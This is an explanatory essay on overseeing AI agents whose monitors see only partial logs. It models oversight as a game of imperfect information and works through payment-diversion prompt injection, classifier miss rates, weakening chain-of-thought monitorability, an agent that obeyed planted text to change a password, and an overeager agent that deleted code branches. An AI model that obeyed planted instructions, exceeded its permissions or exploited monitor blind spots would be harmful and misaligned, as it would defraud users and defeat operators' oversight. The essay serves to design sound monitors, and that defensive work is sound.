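# Overseeing AI agents that act on information their monitors cannot observe

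## The oversight problem and how to write it as a game

An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as reading files and messages, calling other programs, sending e-mail and moving money. Whoever runs the agent can set up a monitor, a person or program that sees part of what happens and may allow an action, block it, flag it or inspect it more closely. The agent usually has information that the monitor lacks. For example, it may have read a document that the monitor sees only as a line in a log. Oversight means deciding which actions to let through based on this partial view. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied such decisions as games in which a player cannot see the whole position. An operator can use their results to work out when a monitor can guarantee that no forbidden action gets through, and what must be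 given up for that guarantee.

One example is a payments assistant in a company's accounts department that reads an item, such as an invoice, e-mail or ticket, and proposes a bank transfer. The transfer is forbidden if an outsider planted the instruction in the item, for instance by adding a line to an invoice with an instruction to pay a different account. Otherwise the instruction is genuine and the transfer is permitted. Security researchers call planting such instructions indirect prompt injection.

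The monitor works from a log that omits the text of the items the assistant reads. For each item, the log shows "internal item read" or "external item read", followed by "transfer proposed" if the assistant acts. Of 100 proposed transfers, 60 follow internal items, and all 60 are genuine. The other 40 follow external items. Of these, 38 are genuine, and outsiders planted the instructions behind the other 2. All 40 leave the same two lines in the log.

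### Why the monitor sees less than the agent

The simplest cause is an incomplete log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, describes a flat log that shows an agent retrieving a web page and later calling an e-mail tool. The log doesn't show whether the recipient's address came from the web page, the user or the model's own reasoning. More detailed records can tie each part of a tool call to its source, but they require storage and labelling work and expose more private data.

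Designers sometimes withhold information from a monitor deliberately. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, called a classifier, allows or blocks actions in place of a human approver. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The engineers remove the agent's prose so that its arguments cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision, and they remove tool results because these can contain hostile text. As a result, if the user never named "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found that name in a query result or made it up.

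Anthropic adds that the classifier rarely needs the missing text, since posting a user's credentials to an outside address is wrong whatever prompted it. But the classifier cannot judge a payment to a supplier's new account from the action alone. The payment is routine if the supplier really changed banks, but it is theft if an outsider wrote the line giving the new account.

A monitor might read the agent's reasoning instead. Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, but access to it is patchy. *Beyond Training* (2026), which tabulates what vendors' documentation offered in May 2026, lists OpenAI as returning only summaries and some Anthropic models as omitting the reasoning by default. The full text can also mislead. In a banking test in *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026), planted text contained a request that the agent change the account password. In one run, the agent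 reasoned about last month's bill and whether the user's message might be a test, but up to the point examined it had mentioned neither a password nor the planted text. That run and all four continuations from the same point then changed the password. This is a single case. In the banking states where outcomes varied, most of the runs that obeyed planted text did discuss it, but so did nearly half of the runs that resisted. Early reasoning was therefore better evidence that the agent had noticed the text than that it would obey.

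Access to reasoning is also likely to become less useful. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured two proxies at OpenAI for how well a monitor can read a model: how much the model can do without writing down its reasoning, and how far it can control what it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes increased how much models could do without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase their control over what they write. They call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

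Supervisors also miss information because there is too much of it to process. In what economists call a principal-agent problem, one party (the principal) hands work to another (the agent) who knows more about it and may want something else. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that a model supervising other models fits this description. Each sub-agent has its own context window, the limited stretch of text a model can take in at once, and what it reads there stays private unless it passes it on. The supervisor usually does not see the sub-agent's reasoning, and the sub-agent's weights can be inspected but are nearly impossible to interpret. To be fully informed, the supervisor would have to receive and process every tool call, retrieved document and line of reasoning. A human does not have time for this, since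 checking can take longer than doing the job. The material also overflows a supervising model's context window, and models lose track of details in long texts.

Rauba and colleagues doubt that better technology will let overseers see everything, partly because agents may hold information in internal representations that no one can read. They also argue that there would be little reason to delegate to agents if watching them took no effort. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same difficulty for the law, which may require humans to oversee agents and subagents that work at superhuman speed and scale.

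People struggle to oversee even a single agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they had no project of their own at stake, but the decline over a session is what one would expect if they had too much to read.

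### The game

Reif (1984), in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, studied games in which each player keeps part of the position private. The version that suits a monitor restricts the view of one player only. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, define it as follows. Player 1 is the monitor and player 2 is everything else. A game structure consists of:

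- a finite set *L* of states, one of which is the initial state. A state describes the whole situation at one moment, including facts hidden from the monitor.
- a finite set Σ of choices for the monitor.
- a set Δ of transitions, each of the form (state, choice, next state). Every state has at least one next state for every choice. Where it has several, player 2 picks.
- a set of observations, each standing for a group of states. The groups form a partition of *L*, which means that every state belongs to exactly one of them.

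In each round, the monitor makes its choice, player 2 picks the next state from those that the choice leaves open, and the monitor receives the observation for that state. Both players know the structure of the game, and the monitor is uncertain only about which state the game is in. A play is the resulting sequence of states and choices, which is infinite because an agent in service has no planned last step.

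Written out in full, the payments example has nine states, two choices (allow and block) and five observations.

| State | Situation | Observation | Next state if "allow" | Next state if "block" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | waiting for an item | idle | I, G or P | I, G or P |
| I | internal item read, instruction genuine | internal item read | I′ or W | I′ or W |
| G | external item read, instruction genuine | external item read | G′ or W | G′ or W |
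| P | external item read, instruction planted | external item read | P′ or W | P′ or W |
| I′ | transfer proposed after I | transfer proposed | D | W |
| G′ | transfer proposed after G | transfer proposed | D | W |
| P′ | transfer proposed after P | transfer proposed | X | W |
| D | genuine transfer carried out | transfer carried out | W | W |
| X | planted transfer carried out | transfer carried out | W | W |

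The monitor's choice matters only in the three states where a transfer is pending. The step from I, G or P back to W covers cases where the assistant reads an item and does nothing, including when it spots a planted instruction and ignores it. "Idle" and "transfer carried out" are there only for bookkeeping. The table omits the figures 60, 38 and 2 because it records which transitions are possible, not how probable they are.

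If the monitor allows everything, one play can begin W, G, G′, D and another W, P, P′, X. Both give the monitor the same observations: idle, external item read, transfer proposed, transfer carried out. A strategy for the monitor assigns a choice to every finite history of play. It is observation-based if it assigns the same choice to any two histories with the same observations and past choices. A real monitor can only follow an observation-based strategy, so it makes the same choice at G′ and P′. *The Non-Cooperative Rational Synthesis Problem for Subgame Perfect Equilibria and omega-regular Objectives* (2024) gives a smaller example, in which the player must make the same choice in two states that look alike and no observation-based strategy guarantees the goal.

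The definition uses histories because a monitor may need earlier observations to tell two states apart. In the payments log, the latest line is "transfer proposed" in both I′ and G′, but the line before it differs. A monitor with memory, unlike one that reads only the latest line, can therefore allow transfers after internal items and block them after external ones. It has to remember the belief support, which is the set of states the situation may be in given everything observed so far.

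The monitor must keep every state of the play within a set *T* of acceptable states, a requirement called the safety objective Safe(*T*). In the example, *T* contains every state except X. A strategy is sure winning if every play that can arise under it meets the objective, whatever player 2 does. A sound monitor is an observation-based strategy that is sure winning for the safety objective.

X and D share an observation, so the monitor can never tell from the log that it has failed. Chatterjee and colleagues require objectives to be stated in terms of observations, and they warn that games with unobservable objectives are harder to solve. Safety objectives avoid most of this difficulty because any violation happens within a finite number of steps, so it is enough to check at each step whether the play may have reached a forbidden state. *Qualitative Concurrent Stochastic Games with Imperfect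 Information* (2009) defines its objectives, including safety objectives, on the states themselves and carries them over into a game where the player's knowledge is part of the position. An operator can therefore include X in the game even though the monitor cannot detect it from the log.

Real logs are noisier than a partition, which gives each state exactly one label. A shared mailbox might appear as "internal" one day and "external" another. Chatterjee and colleagues handle overlapping observations by treating each pair of a state and a possible label as a separate state, and player 2 picks the label along with the state.

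### What goes into the state, and what the monitor may do

The state has to include every fact that determines whether an action is forbidden or affects what can happen later. One such fact is where an instruction came from, and the state has to keep it for a long time. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) holds that an action that first entered through untrusted content keeps that origin, no matter how much ordinary work follows or how often the same value reappears. Suppose the assistant reads a planted account number on Monday and saves it to the address book, then pays that account on Thursday after reading an internal ticket. In the nine-state table, the mark "planted" disappears on the return to W, so an assistant with an address book needs more states that preserve the mark.

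External origin alone does not make a transfer forbidden, or all 40 external items would count as forbidden. *AgentTracer* (2026), a system that traces tool calls back to what prompted them, illustrates the distinction with the request "pay the bill in bill.txt", where the file may supply the payee and the amount but not a new task. Likewise, in the 38 genuine transfers, an outsider wrote the invoice and the company meant to pay it.

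Drawing the line elsewhere gives different verdicts. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys outside text. It counts a leak only if the reference agent could not have leaked the same thing. In one example, a user has agreed to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, and an e-mail that doesn't ask for one obtains the calendar through a planted instruction. This does not count as a leak, because a genuine request would have obtained the same calendar. If the planted instruction also asks for a private reset code, the agent fails the test. A payments operator who judged by where the instruction came from would reject the agent in both cases. The theory takes the set of forbidden states as given, so the operator has to decide where to draw the line.

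The game must also define the monitor's powers carefully. Every transfer has to go through the monitor, and a block has to take effect before the money leaves. A power to reverse payments afterwards would give a different game, and *Regulating AI Agents* points out that rollback may be impossible for irreversible actions. Play continues after a block. Claude Code's classifier returns a refusal to the agent with the reason, the agent tries another route, and a human steps in only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. In the payments game, too, every block leads back to W and player 2 may try again, so a sound monitor has to stop every planted transfer.

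Asking a human for approval is another power, and its value depends on exactly what the approval covers. Suppose a clerk's "yes" unlocks the next transfer, whoever the payee is. Dongol works through the equivalent case for e-mail, in which a planted instruction triggers a message before the reply the user approved goes out. That message uses up the approval and sends private data to the attacker, and the approved reply is never sent. If the approval covers only the exact content of the reply, the planted message can no longer carry the private data out this way. The clerk in the model should also resemble a real one. Given the evidence from the 1,053 testers, the game should not assume that "the human catches it" every time.

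### One fully informed opponent

Player 2 represents the outsider who writes an invoice, the colleague who forwards it, the language model that obeys or ignores it, and chance. The game combines them into a single opponent who sees the whole state and picks every open transition.

A practical reason for merging them is that the monitor responds the same way whoever is behind the action. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, it follows a planted instruction, or it pursues a goal of its own. In each case the defence is to block the action. The incidents in the company's records came from overeager agents, such as one that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise calls for monitoring that catches mistakes as well as unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.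 A worst-case opponent covers all these cases because it is defined by what can happen, so the payments monitor never has to decide whether the assistant was malicious, deceived or confused.

Letting the opponent, player 2, see the full state does not make sure winning any harder for the monitor. As Doyen and Raskin explain in *Games with Imperfect Information*, a sure-winning strategy has to succeed in every play that can arise, and what player 2 sees does not affect which plays can arise. If a monitor's rule fails, it fails in at least one play, and player 2 can produce that play by making the move listed for step *n* at each step *n*. This requires only counting the rounds, not knowing anything about the monitor, and an opponent moving blindly could make the same moves by chance.

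There is a fair case that the assumption is too pessimistic. Of the 100 transfers, 98 are genuine, most suppliers are honest, and Anthropic says it does not currently see misaligned models in practice. A monitor built against an all-powerful enemy will refuse work that a less strict one would approve. There are milder models, such as rational synthesis, the problem named in the title of the 2024 work with the two look-alike states. There, the other players pursue their own objectives instead of simply opposing player 1. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also gives the agent and the human separate rewards.

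The reply is that one member of the crowd is an opponent. An outsider who plants instructions can see which ones led to payment and write the next invoice accordingly. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks, tailored to the defence in place, got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The rate of 2 in 40 describes past invoices, and the attacker can change it. A guarantee against the worst case also holds for every milder agent whose possible moves are in the model, whereas a guarantee that depends on the agent's goals fails if someone has misjudged them.

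This reply is convincing for payments but less convincing for actions that are easy to undo. Claude Code lets its agent edit files inside the project without consulting the classifier, because version control makes those edits easy to review. A worst-case guarantee would add little for such edits.

The modeler can also adjust how pessimistic the game is, since the opponent can only use transitions that are in the model. In the agents Dongol studies, a trusted program fixes and runs the plan, so the language model cannot skip or alter a step. The attacker can still choose which outside text the model obeys and when. Giving the opponent a single extra power can change whether the player has a winning strategy, as a puzzle from Doyen and Raskin shows. Three coins lie on a table, two heads up and one tails up. The player is told only the number of heads, and she wants to get all three heads up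 without ever having all three tails up. Each turn she names a coin and the opponent has to flip it. If the opponent can do nothing else, she wins by trying the coins one after another and remembering what happened. If the opponent may also swap the other two coins after each flip, no deterministic strategy is sure to win. Each power left out of the opponent's moves is therefore an assumption that the operator must be able to defend.

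### Sound is not the same as useful

Soundness rules out misses, which are forbidden actions that the monitor allows. It does not limit false blocks, which are permitted actions that the monitor stops. A monitor that blocks all 100 transfers is sound but makes 98 false blocks. Blocking only after external items is also sound and makes 38 false blocks. Allowing everything makes no false blocks but 2 misses. With this log, no rule can be sound and also allow every permitted transfer.

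A definition of security may not reveal this loss of usefulness. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call trivially passes his test. The reference agent runs under the same monitor, so its calls are denied too and the comparison shows no loss. He therefore asks for a separate check that the agent still completes its task.

Deployed monitors are usually not sound in the strict sense, and their makers trade off blocking harmless actions against missing dangerous ones. In Anthropic's first published figures for auto mode, a fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones taken from real sessions. Adding a slower second stage, which re-examines whatever the first one flags, cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 dangerous actions, whereas the harmless sample had 10,000. Anthropic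 does not offer auto mode as a guarantee and advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

### How a modelling error shows

A proof of soundness covers the model, and the nine-state table implicitly assumes that no outsider can plant an instruction in an internal item, because it has no state for that case. Suppose a colleague pastes a supplier's e-mail containing such an instruction into an internal ticket. The log records "internal item read", the monitor follows its supposedly sound rule and allows the transfer, and the money goes to the outsider. Dongol warns of the same mistake with calendars. His theorems assume that an attacker cannot write to trusted sources, so a calendar that accepts invitations from outside is not a trusted source, even if it looks internal.

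Some errors of this kind quickly become apparent. If "transfer carried out" appeared straight after a block, no state in the model would match, and the operator would know that the assistant had another way to reach the bank. Dongol says his assumptions fail in cases such as an agent with an unmonitored browser or memory that carries over from one session to the next. The pasted e-mail gives no such sign, because it produces the same log lines as the 60 genuine internal transfers. The company learns of the theft from an unpaid supplier, if at all.

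A monitor can also lose information in this way when one agent delegates work to another. Inside a Claude Code subagent, the delegating agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so every task looks as if the user authorised it. Anthropic therefore runs a check when the task is delegated, while the monitor can still see that an agent, not the user, chose it.

Anthropic also fixed an omission of this kind after tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Sending code to a repository is routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public, so the classifier now checks the destination before the code is sent. The classifier's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it the destination and other facts about its surroundings.

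To repair the payments game, we add two states, one for a planted instruction in an internal item and one for the transfer that the assistant proposes from it. "Transfer proposed" can then mean a permitted or a forbidden transfer after internal items too, so the only sound rule left on this log is to block everything. False blocks rise from 38 to 98, although none of the 60 internal items on record contained a planted instruction. The company could instead keep planted instructions out of internal items, for example by having the ticket system log any ticket with pasted outside text as an external item. The game would then not need the two extra states, as long as the ticket system does this reliably.

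## Testing whether a sound monitor exists

The payments game is small enough that an operator can find its sound rules by inspection. Models of real deployments are usually too large for this, so the operator needs a procedure that either produces a sound monitor or proves that none exists. The standard procedure extends a construction that Reif used for safety objectives. It replaces the hidden state with the belief support, which the monitor can compute from its own log. The result is a game of perfect information, which is easy to solve.

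### Updating the belief support

At the start, the belief support contains only the initial state. After each round, the monitor updates it in two steps:

1. Take every state that can follow a state in the current support, given the choice the monitor has just made.
2. Keep only the states that fit the new observation.

Let *K* be the current support and *o* the new observation. Post(*K*) is the set of states that one transition can reach from *K* under the monitor's choice, and γ(*o*) is the set of all states that give observation *o*. The new support is

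*K*′ = Post(*K*) ∩ γ(*o*).

In the payments game, the support starts as {W}. Whatever the monitor chooses, the next state is I, G or P, so Post({W}) = {I, G, P}. If the log entry is "internal item read", only I is consistent with it, so the support becomes {I}. If the entry is "external item read", the support becomes {G, P}.

Suppose the next line is "transfer proposed". From {I}, the play can go to I′ or W. Only I′ fits the new line, so the support becomes {I′} and the transfer is certainly genuine. From {G, P}, the play can go to G′, P′ or W. Only G′ and P′ fit the line, so the support becomes {G′, P′}. This is a mixed belief support, meaning that the proposed action is permitted in one of its states and forbidden in another.

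The update ignores how likely each transition is. If planted instructions fell from 2 in 40 external items to 1 in 40,000, the support after an external item would still be {G, P}. The same holds for shields, programs that keep a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents must reach a goal while avoiding bad states. If an agent can do so from one probability distribution over states, it can do so from any other with the same support. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses the same update to avoid relying on exact probabilities.

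### A game played on belief supports

Chatterjee and colleagues build a second game whose positions are belief supports. In each round, the monitor makes a choice, player 2 picks one of the observations that could follow, and the update formula gives the next support. The monitor can always compute its position in this game from the log and its own past choices.

Nine states have 511 non-empty subsets, but only seven of them can arise as supports in the payments game. (In the worst case, the number of supports grows exponentially with the number of states.)

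| Belief support | Next support if "allow" | Next support if "block" |
|---|---|---|
| {W} | {I} or {G, P} | {I} or {G, P} |
| {I} | {I′} or {W} | {I′} or {W} |
| {G, P} | {G′, P′} or {W} | {G′, P′} or {W} |
| {I′} | {D} | {W} |
| {G′, P′} | {D, X} | {W} |
| {D} | {W} | {W} |
| {D, X} | {W} | {W} |

The construction works only if the monitor has the same choices in all states that look alike to it. *On Reif's algorithm for games of incomplete information* shows what goes wrong otherwise. In Reif's version, a player moves directly to a new position instead of picking from a fixed list such as "allow" and "block". Reif therefore requires positions that look alike to the player to lead to next positions that also look alike.

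The note drops this requirement and gives an example of a game that the algorithm gets wrong. Player 2 secretly picks one of two positions that look the same to player 1. Player 1 has only one move in each position, a winning one in the first and a losing one in the second. The algorithm pools the two moves, lets player 1 pick the winning one and outputs that she wins the game. But player 2 can pick the second position, where the winning move doesn't exist. A payments operator would make the same mistake by giving the monitor a choice called "let a genuine transfer through", which is possible at G′ but not at P′.

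### Why the two games have the same answer

Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the monitor has an observation-based sure-winning strategy in the original game exactly when it has a sure-winning strategy in the game on supports. For a safety objective, winning the game on supports means never entering a support that contains a forbidden state.

Suppose first that the monitor can win the game on supports. In the original game, it computes the support from its log and makes the choice that the winning strategy gives for that support. Identical logs give identical supports, so this strategy is observation-based. The true state is always in the support. At the start, the support contains only the initial state, and each update keeps the new true state because that state can follow the old one and fits the new observation. The winning strategy keeps forbidden states out of the support, so the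 true state is never forbidden.

Now suppose the monitor has a sound strategy in the original game. All states in a support give the same observation, so a sequence of supports and choices corresponds to exactly one log. In the game on supports, the monitor makes the choice its original strategy gives for that log. Suppose this led to a support containing a forbidden state, such as {D, X}. The update adds a state only if some stretch of play ends there and produces the same log, so at least one such stretch ends in X. The original strategy gives the same choices along that stretch because the log is the same. It would therefore allow a planted transfer, which contradicts its soundness.

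The second direction means that if the search finds no way for the monitor to win the game on supports, no monitor that reads the same log is sound, even one with unlimited memory or a far more capable language model. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because every choice a sound monitor might make has to be safe.

### The fixed-point test

The game on supports can be solved by elimination, using a method that Doyen and Raskin describe for safety games in general:

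1. List all supports that contain no forbidden state.
2. Discard a support if every choice there could lead to a support that is not on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing more drops out.

A sound monitor exists exactly when the initial support is still on the list at the end. To write this as a formula, let *R*₀ be the first list and let Cpre(*R*) be the set of supports from which some choice keeps every possible next support inside *R*. Each new list is then

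*R*ᵢ₊₁ = *R*₀ ∩ Cpre(*R*ᵢ).

After *i* rounds, the list holds the supports from which the monitor can avoid forbidden states for at least *i* more steps. The list starts out finite and can only shrink, so the process must stop. The final list is called a fixed point because applying the formula again leaves it unchanged.

In the payments game, the first list contains every support in the table except {D, X}. At {G′, P′}, "allow" leads to {D, X}, but "block" leads to {W}, so {G′, P′} stays. The other supports stay too, and the test ends after one round. Since {W} is still on the list, a sound monitor exists.

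The final list also gives the monitor's rule. In each support, the monitor may make any choice that cannot lead outside the list. Both choices qualify at {I′}, but only "block" qualifies at {G′, P′}. So every sound monitor for this log must block all 40 transfers that follow external items, and it need not block any others.

A monitor needs memory to follow this rule, because the latest log line is the same at {I′} and {G′, P′}. A monitor that reads only that line can be sound only by blocking all 100 transfers.

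In other games, soundness itself requires memory. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot moving towards a wall with two doors. One door spans heights 0 to 1 and the other 2 to 3. The robot starts at an unknown height between 0 and 6 and can rise or fall by at most 1 per step. After the first step, a beacon reports the robot's height, but the reading is 1 too high or 1 too low, and the robot never finds out which.

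The robot can still be certain of getting through. It remembers the reading, adds each later move to it, and steers until the total lies between 1 and 2. Its true height is then either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, so it passes through one door or the other. The six steps left after the beacon are enough to do this from any reading. Without memory the robot cannot win, because its later observations give no information about its height.

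The robot never learns which of two states it is in, but it doesn't need to, because the same move is safe in both. Similarly, a monitor has a problem only when no single choice is safe in every state in its support.

### Checking a monitor that already exists

An operator who already has a monitor, perhaps from a vendor, may want to know whether it is sound. Pan and colleagues give a check that doesn't require computing every support. The operator assigns a set of states to each value the monitor's memory can take, then verifies three conditions. The set for the initial memory value must contain every possible initial state. No set may contain a forbidden state. From any state in a set, every transition under the monitor's choice must lead to a state in the set for the updated memory value. If all three hold, the monitor is sound.

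For the payments log, a monitor with one bit of memory passes. The bit is either "clear" or "hold", and the monitor allows everything while it is "clear" and blocks everything while it is "hold". An "external item read" line sets the bit to "hold", a "transfer proposed" line leaves it unchanged, and any other line sets it to "clear". The operator assigns {W, I, I′, D} to "clear" and {G, P, G′, P′} to "hold".

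The initial state W is in the "clear" set and X is in neither set, so only the transitions remain to be checked. From G′ or P′, for example, the monitor blocks and the play returns to W. The log then shows "idle" and the memory switches to "clear", whose set contains W. The other transitions pass in the same way. One bit of memory can therefore replace the seven supports, with the same 38 false blocks.

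The check can also locate a fault. Suppose the operator adds the two states for a planted instruction pasted into an internal ticket. Both look like ordinary internal items in the log, so the "clear" set has to include them. The monitor then allows the planted transfer, which leads to X, a state that no set is allowed to contain. The check therefore fails at the transition by which the money would leave.

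A sound monitor can fail the check if the sets are too large. For the robot, it would be correct to record that the true height is within 1 of the adjusted reading. But at an adjusted reading of 1.5, that set runs from 0.5 to 2.5 and includes the solid wall between the doors, so the check fails even though the robot's strategy is safe. Proving that it is safe requires the more precise fact that only the two end points are possible.

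### A case with no sound monitor

The payments game had to pass the fixed-point test because a block always leads back to W. Whenever blocking is harmless in every acceptable state, a monitor that blocks everything is sound, and the only open question is how much permitted work a sound monitor must block. The test is more informative when stopping an agent can itself do harm.

Stopping can do harm during a database migration, which is a scripted series of changes to a database's layout. Flyway, a tool that runs such scripts, normally wraps each one in a transaction, so a failure partway through undoes the whole script. But MySQL and Oracle make each layout change permanent as soon as it runs. Redgate's *Migration transaction handling* explains that Flyway then can't roll back cleanly, and someone may have to clean up by hand. The documentation for Django, a framework for building websites,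 also warns that after a failed migration on MySQL, it is impossible to go back to an earlier point.

Suppose an agent is moving suppliers' account numbers to a new column in a database of this kind. Its script is meant to copy the numbers, switch the payment program to the new column, and then delete the old one. The monitor's log shows that the agent now proposes to delete the old column, but not whether the earlier steps worked.

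In state A, both steps worked, so payments use the new column. But the screen where clerks update account numbers keeps writing to the old column until that column is deleted. If the monitor stops the agent now, the payment program will miss later updates and send money to the wrong accounts. In state B, the copying stopped partway and the payment program still uses the old column. Stopping the agent is harmless here, but deleting the old column would destroy account numbers that exist nowhere else.

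| State | Situation | Observation | Next state if "allow" | Next state if "block" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | migration running | running | A or B | A or B |
| A | earlier steps worked | deletion proposed | F | H |
| B | copying broke off | deletion proposed | H | F |
| F | ended without harm | ended | F | F |
| H | ended with harm | ended | H | H |

H is the only forbidden state, so the first list in the fixed-point test includes {M}, {A, B} and {F}. From {A, B}, both "allow" and "block" lead to {F, H}, so the first round discards {A, B}. From {M}, both choices lead to {A, B}, so the second round discards {M}. Because {M} is the initial support, no sound monitor exists.

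The failure comes entirely from the log. A monitor that could tell A from B would allow the deletion in A and block it in B. More generally, Chatterjee and colleagues show that a monitor that can win from one support can also win from any smaller one, so additional observations never hurt. (Faster versions of the test use this fact to store only the largest surviving supports.)

No single state defeats every monitor here, because a monitor that allows the deletion fails in state B and one that blocks it fails in state A. Doyen and Raskin point out that games with imperfect information can leave both players without a sure-winning strategy. This can mislead a company investigating an incident. After harm in state B, it will seem that the monitor should have blocked the deletion, and after harm in state A, that it should have allowed it. Each finding is correct about its incident, but reversing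 the rule only exposes the company to harm in the other state.

Letting the monitor refuse to start the migration could help. A block at M would then lead to F, {M} would stay on the list, and the only sound monitor would refuse every migration of this kind. A different database could also help. Flyway can fully roll back a failed script if the database supports layout changes inside a transaction. If all three of the agent's steps were in one such script, a block in state A would undo them, and blocking would be harmless again.

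Pan and colleagues' test problems include a spacecraft lander with a similar dilemma. It must not shut down its engine too early or too late, but its touchdown signals are unreliable. Their program, Verena, handles games like this, which have infinitely many states because they include all possible heights and speeds. To prove that no winning strategy exists, Verena looks for a number of rounds that no strategy can be sure to survive. For the migration, that number is two. Verena solved 29 of 30 problems, either finding a strategy or proving there was none, in a median time of 15.6 seconds. Such a search may never end when there are infinitely many states, whereas the fixed-point test always ends on a finite model.

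### Harm that the log does not show

Chatterjee and colleagues' theorem does not directly cover harm that the log does not show, such as X in the payments game or H in the migration. The proof above covers it, because the proof depends only on whether a support contains a forbidden state.

*The Complexity of Partial-Observation Parity Games* reaches the same result by changing the game. It turns each forbidden state into a dead end that the play can never leave, which doesn't change who wins because the monitor has already lost by then. It then gives the dead ends their own observation, X. Seeing X doesn't help the monitor, because the game is over. Not seeing X doesn't help either. It would show that an allowed transfer was genuine only if allowing the transfer could have led to X, and a sound monitor never makes a choice that could lead to X. An operator can therefore run the test as if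 failures were visible and use the resulting monitor on a log where they are not.

This works because a safety violation happens at a definite step. Other requirements concern the indefinite future. Suppose an agent has to keep backing up the company's ledger for as long as it runs. No finite stretch of play violates this requirement, because the next backup might still come.

Belief supports are not enough to check such a requirement if the backups are hidden, because they list the possible states at each step but not which state leads to which. Suppose the latest backup is either fresh or stale and the log doesn't show which. In one system, the two states alternate. In another, the initial state never changes. The support is {fresh, stale} at every step in both systems, but the first always meets the requirement, while the second may never make a backup.

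The theorem's proof shows where visibility matters. For requirements about the indefinite future, the second direction of the proof needs an infinite play that produces the log, because no finite stretch can reveal a violation. Chatterjee and colleagues use König's lemma, which says that an infinite network branching out from one point contains an endless path if each point has only finitely many arrows leaving it. Here the points are the states in the successive supports and the arrows are the possible transitions. All such paths have the same log, so any of them will do if the requirement depends only on the log. But if it depends on hidden states, one path may meet the requirement while another violates it.

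Chatterjee and Doyen solve this by running an automaton alongside the game. They start with an automaton that accepts a log if at least one play that violates the requirement could have produced it. From this they build another that accepts exactly the remaining logs, which only successful plays could have produced. The monitor can follow the second automaton's state, which makes the requirement visible. But this automaton can be exponentially larger than the original game, and building it takes much more complicated techniques than the support update.

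An operator can often avoid this work by setting a deadline. "At least one backup every 24 hours" is a safety objective, because a missed deadline occurs at a definite step. The state must then include the number of hours since the last backup, and states where that number exceeds 24 are forbidden. Supports built from these larger states do distinguish the two backup systems, because the count stays far below 24 if the states alternate every hour but soon exceeds it if the backup is permanently stale.

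## What a monitor can prove after the fact

Some monitors cannot prevent a forbidden action, but they may be able to prove afterward that one happened, or that none did. For example, an auditor who reads the payment log in the evening can only flag transfers that the bank has already carried out.

### When a flag is certain

A monitor that only flags violations can use the same belief support as one that blocks them. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (Yin, 2019) distinguishes three cases. If every state in the support is a violation, a violation has certainly occurred, and if no state is, none has occurred. If only some states are violations, the log is consistent with either outcome, so a monitor that must answer yes or no risks a false alarm or a missed violation. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking systems while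 they run, allows the monitor a third answer, "?", for this mixed case.

In the payments log, the monitor can clear all 60 transfers that follow internal items. The other 40 have mixed support {D, X}, meaning the monitor can't rule out either D or X. Of these, 38 are genuine and 2 are planted, so flagging all of them would produce 38 false alarms, while flagging none would miss the 2 planted transfers.

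The model's states must also record whether a violation has occurred, information that is lost in the nine-state table on the return to W. Yin avoids this by keeping faulty and fault-free states separate, so that a play never returns to a fault-free state after a fault. The payments model can do the same by marking in each state whether a planted transfer has gone out, which at most doubles the number of states.

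Now suppose the company ends each day's log with a line reading "dispute" or "no dispute". A supplier whose money went to an outsider always files a dispute within 30 days, and nobody files one for any other reason. On the day of an external transfer, the support still includes states with and without a theft. A "dispute" line removes every state without a theft, so the monitor can flag with certainty. If the dispute identifies the payment, the monitor also knows which transfer was planted. Once 30 days have passed since the last transfer, the monitor has correctly cleared 98 transfers and flagged 2.

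By then the money is gone, so the safety objective has failed, but the company can still suspend the assistant or change its rules before another theft. The monitor's certainty also depends on suppliers never disputing a genuine payment by mistake. If one ever does, a "dispute" line leaves a mixed support too.

### Recognising every violation within a fixed delay

A system is diagnosable if there is a number *k* such that, whenever a fault occurs at step *t*, every play with the same observations up to step *t* + *k* also contains a fault by that step. Bollig proves that this holds exactly when some monitor flags every fault within *k* steps and never raises a false alarm. A single monitor can also rule out faults with the same delay. If no fault has occurred by step *t* + *k*, the monitor can then be certain that none had occurred by step *t*. In the payments example, the delay is 30 days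 for both flagging faults and ruling them out.

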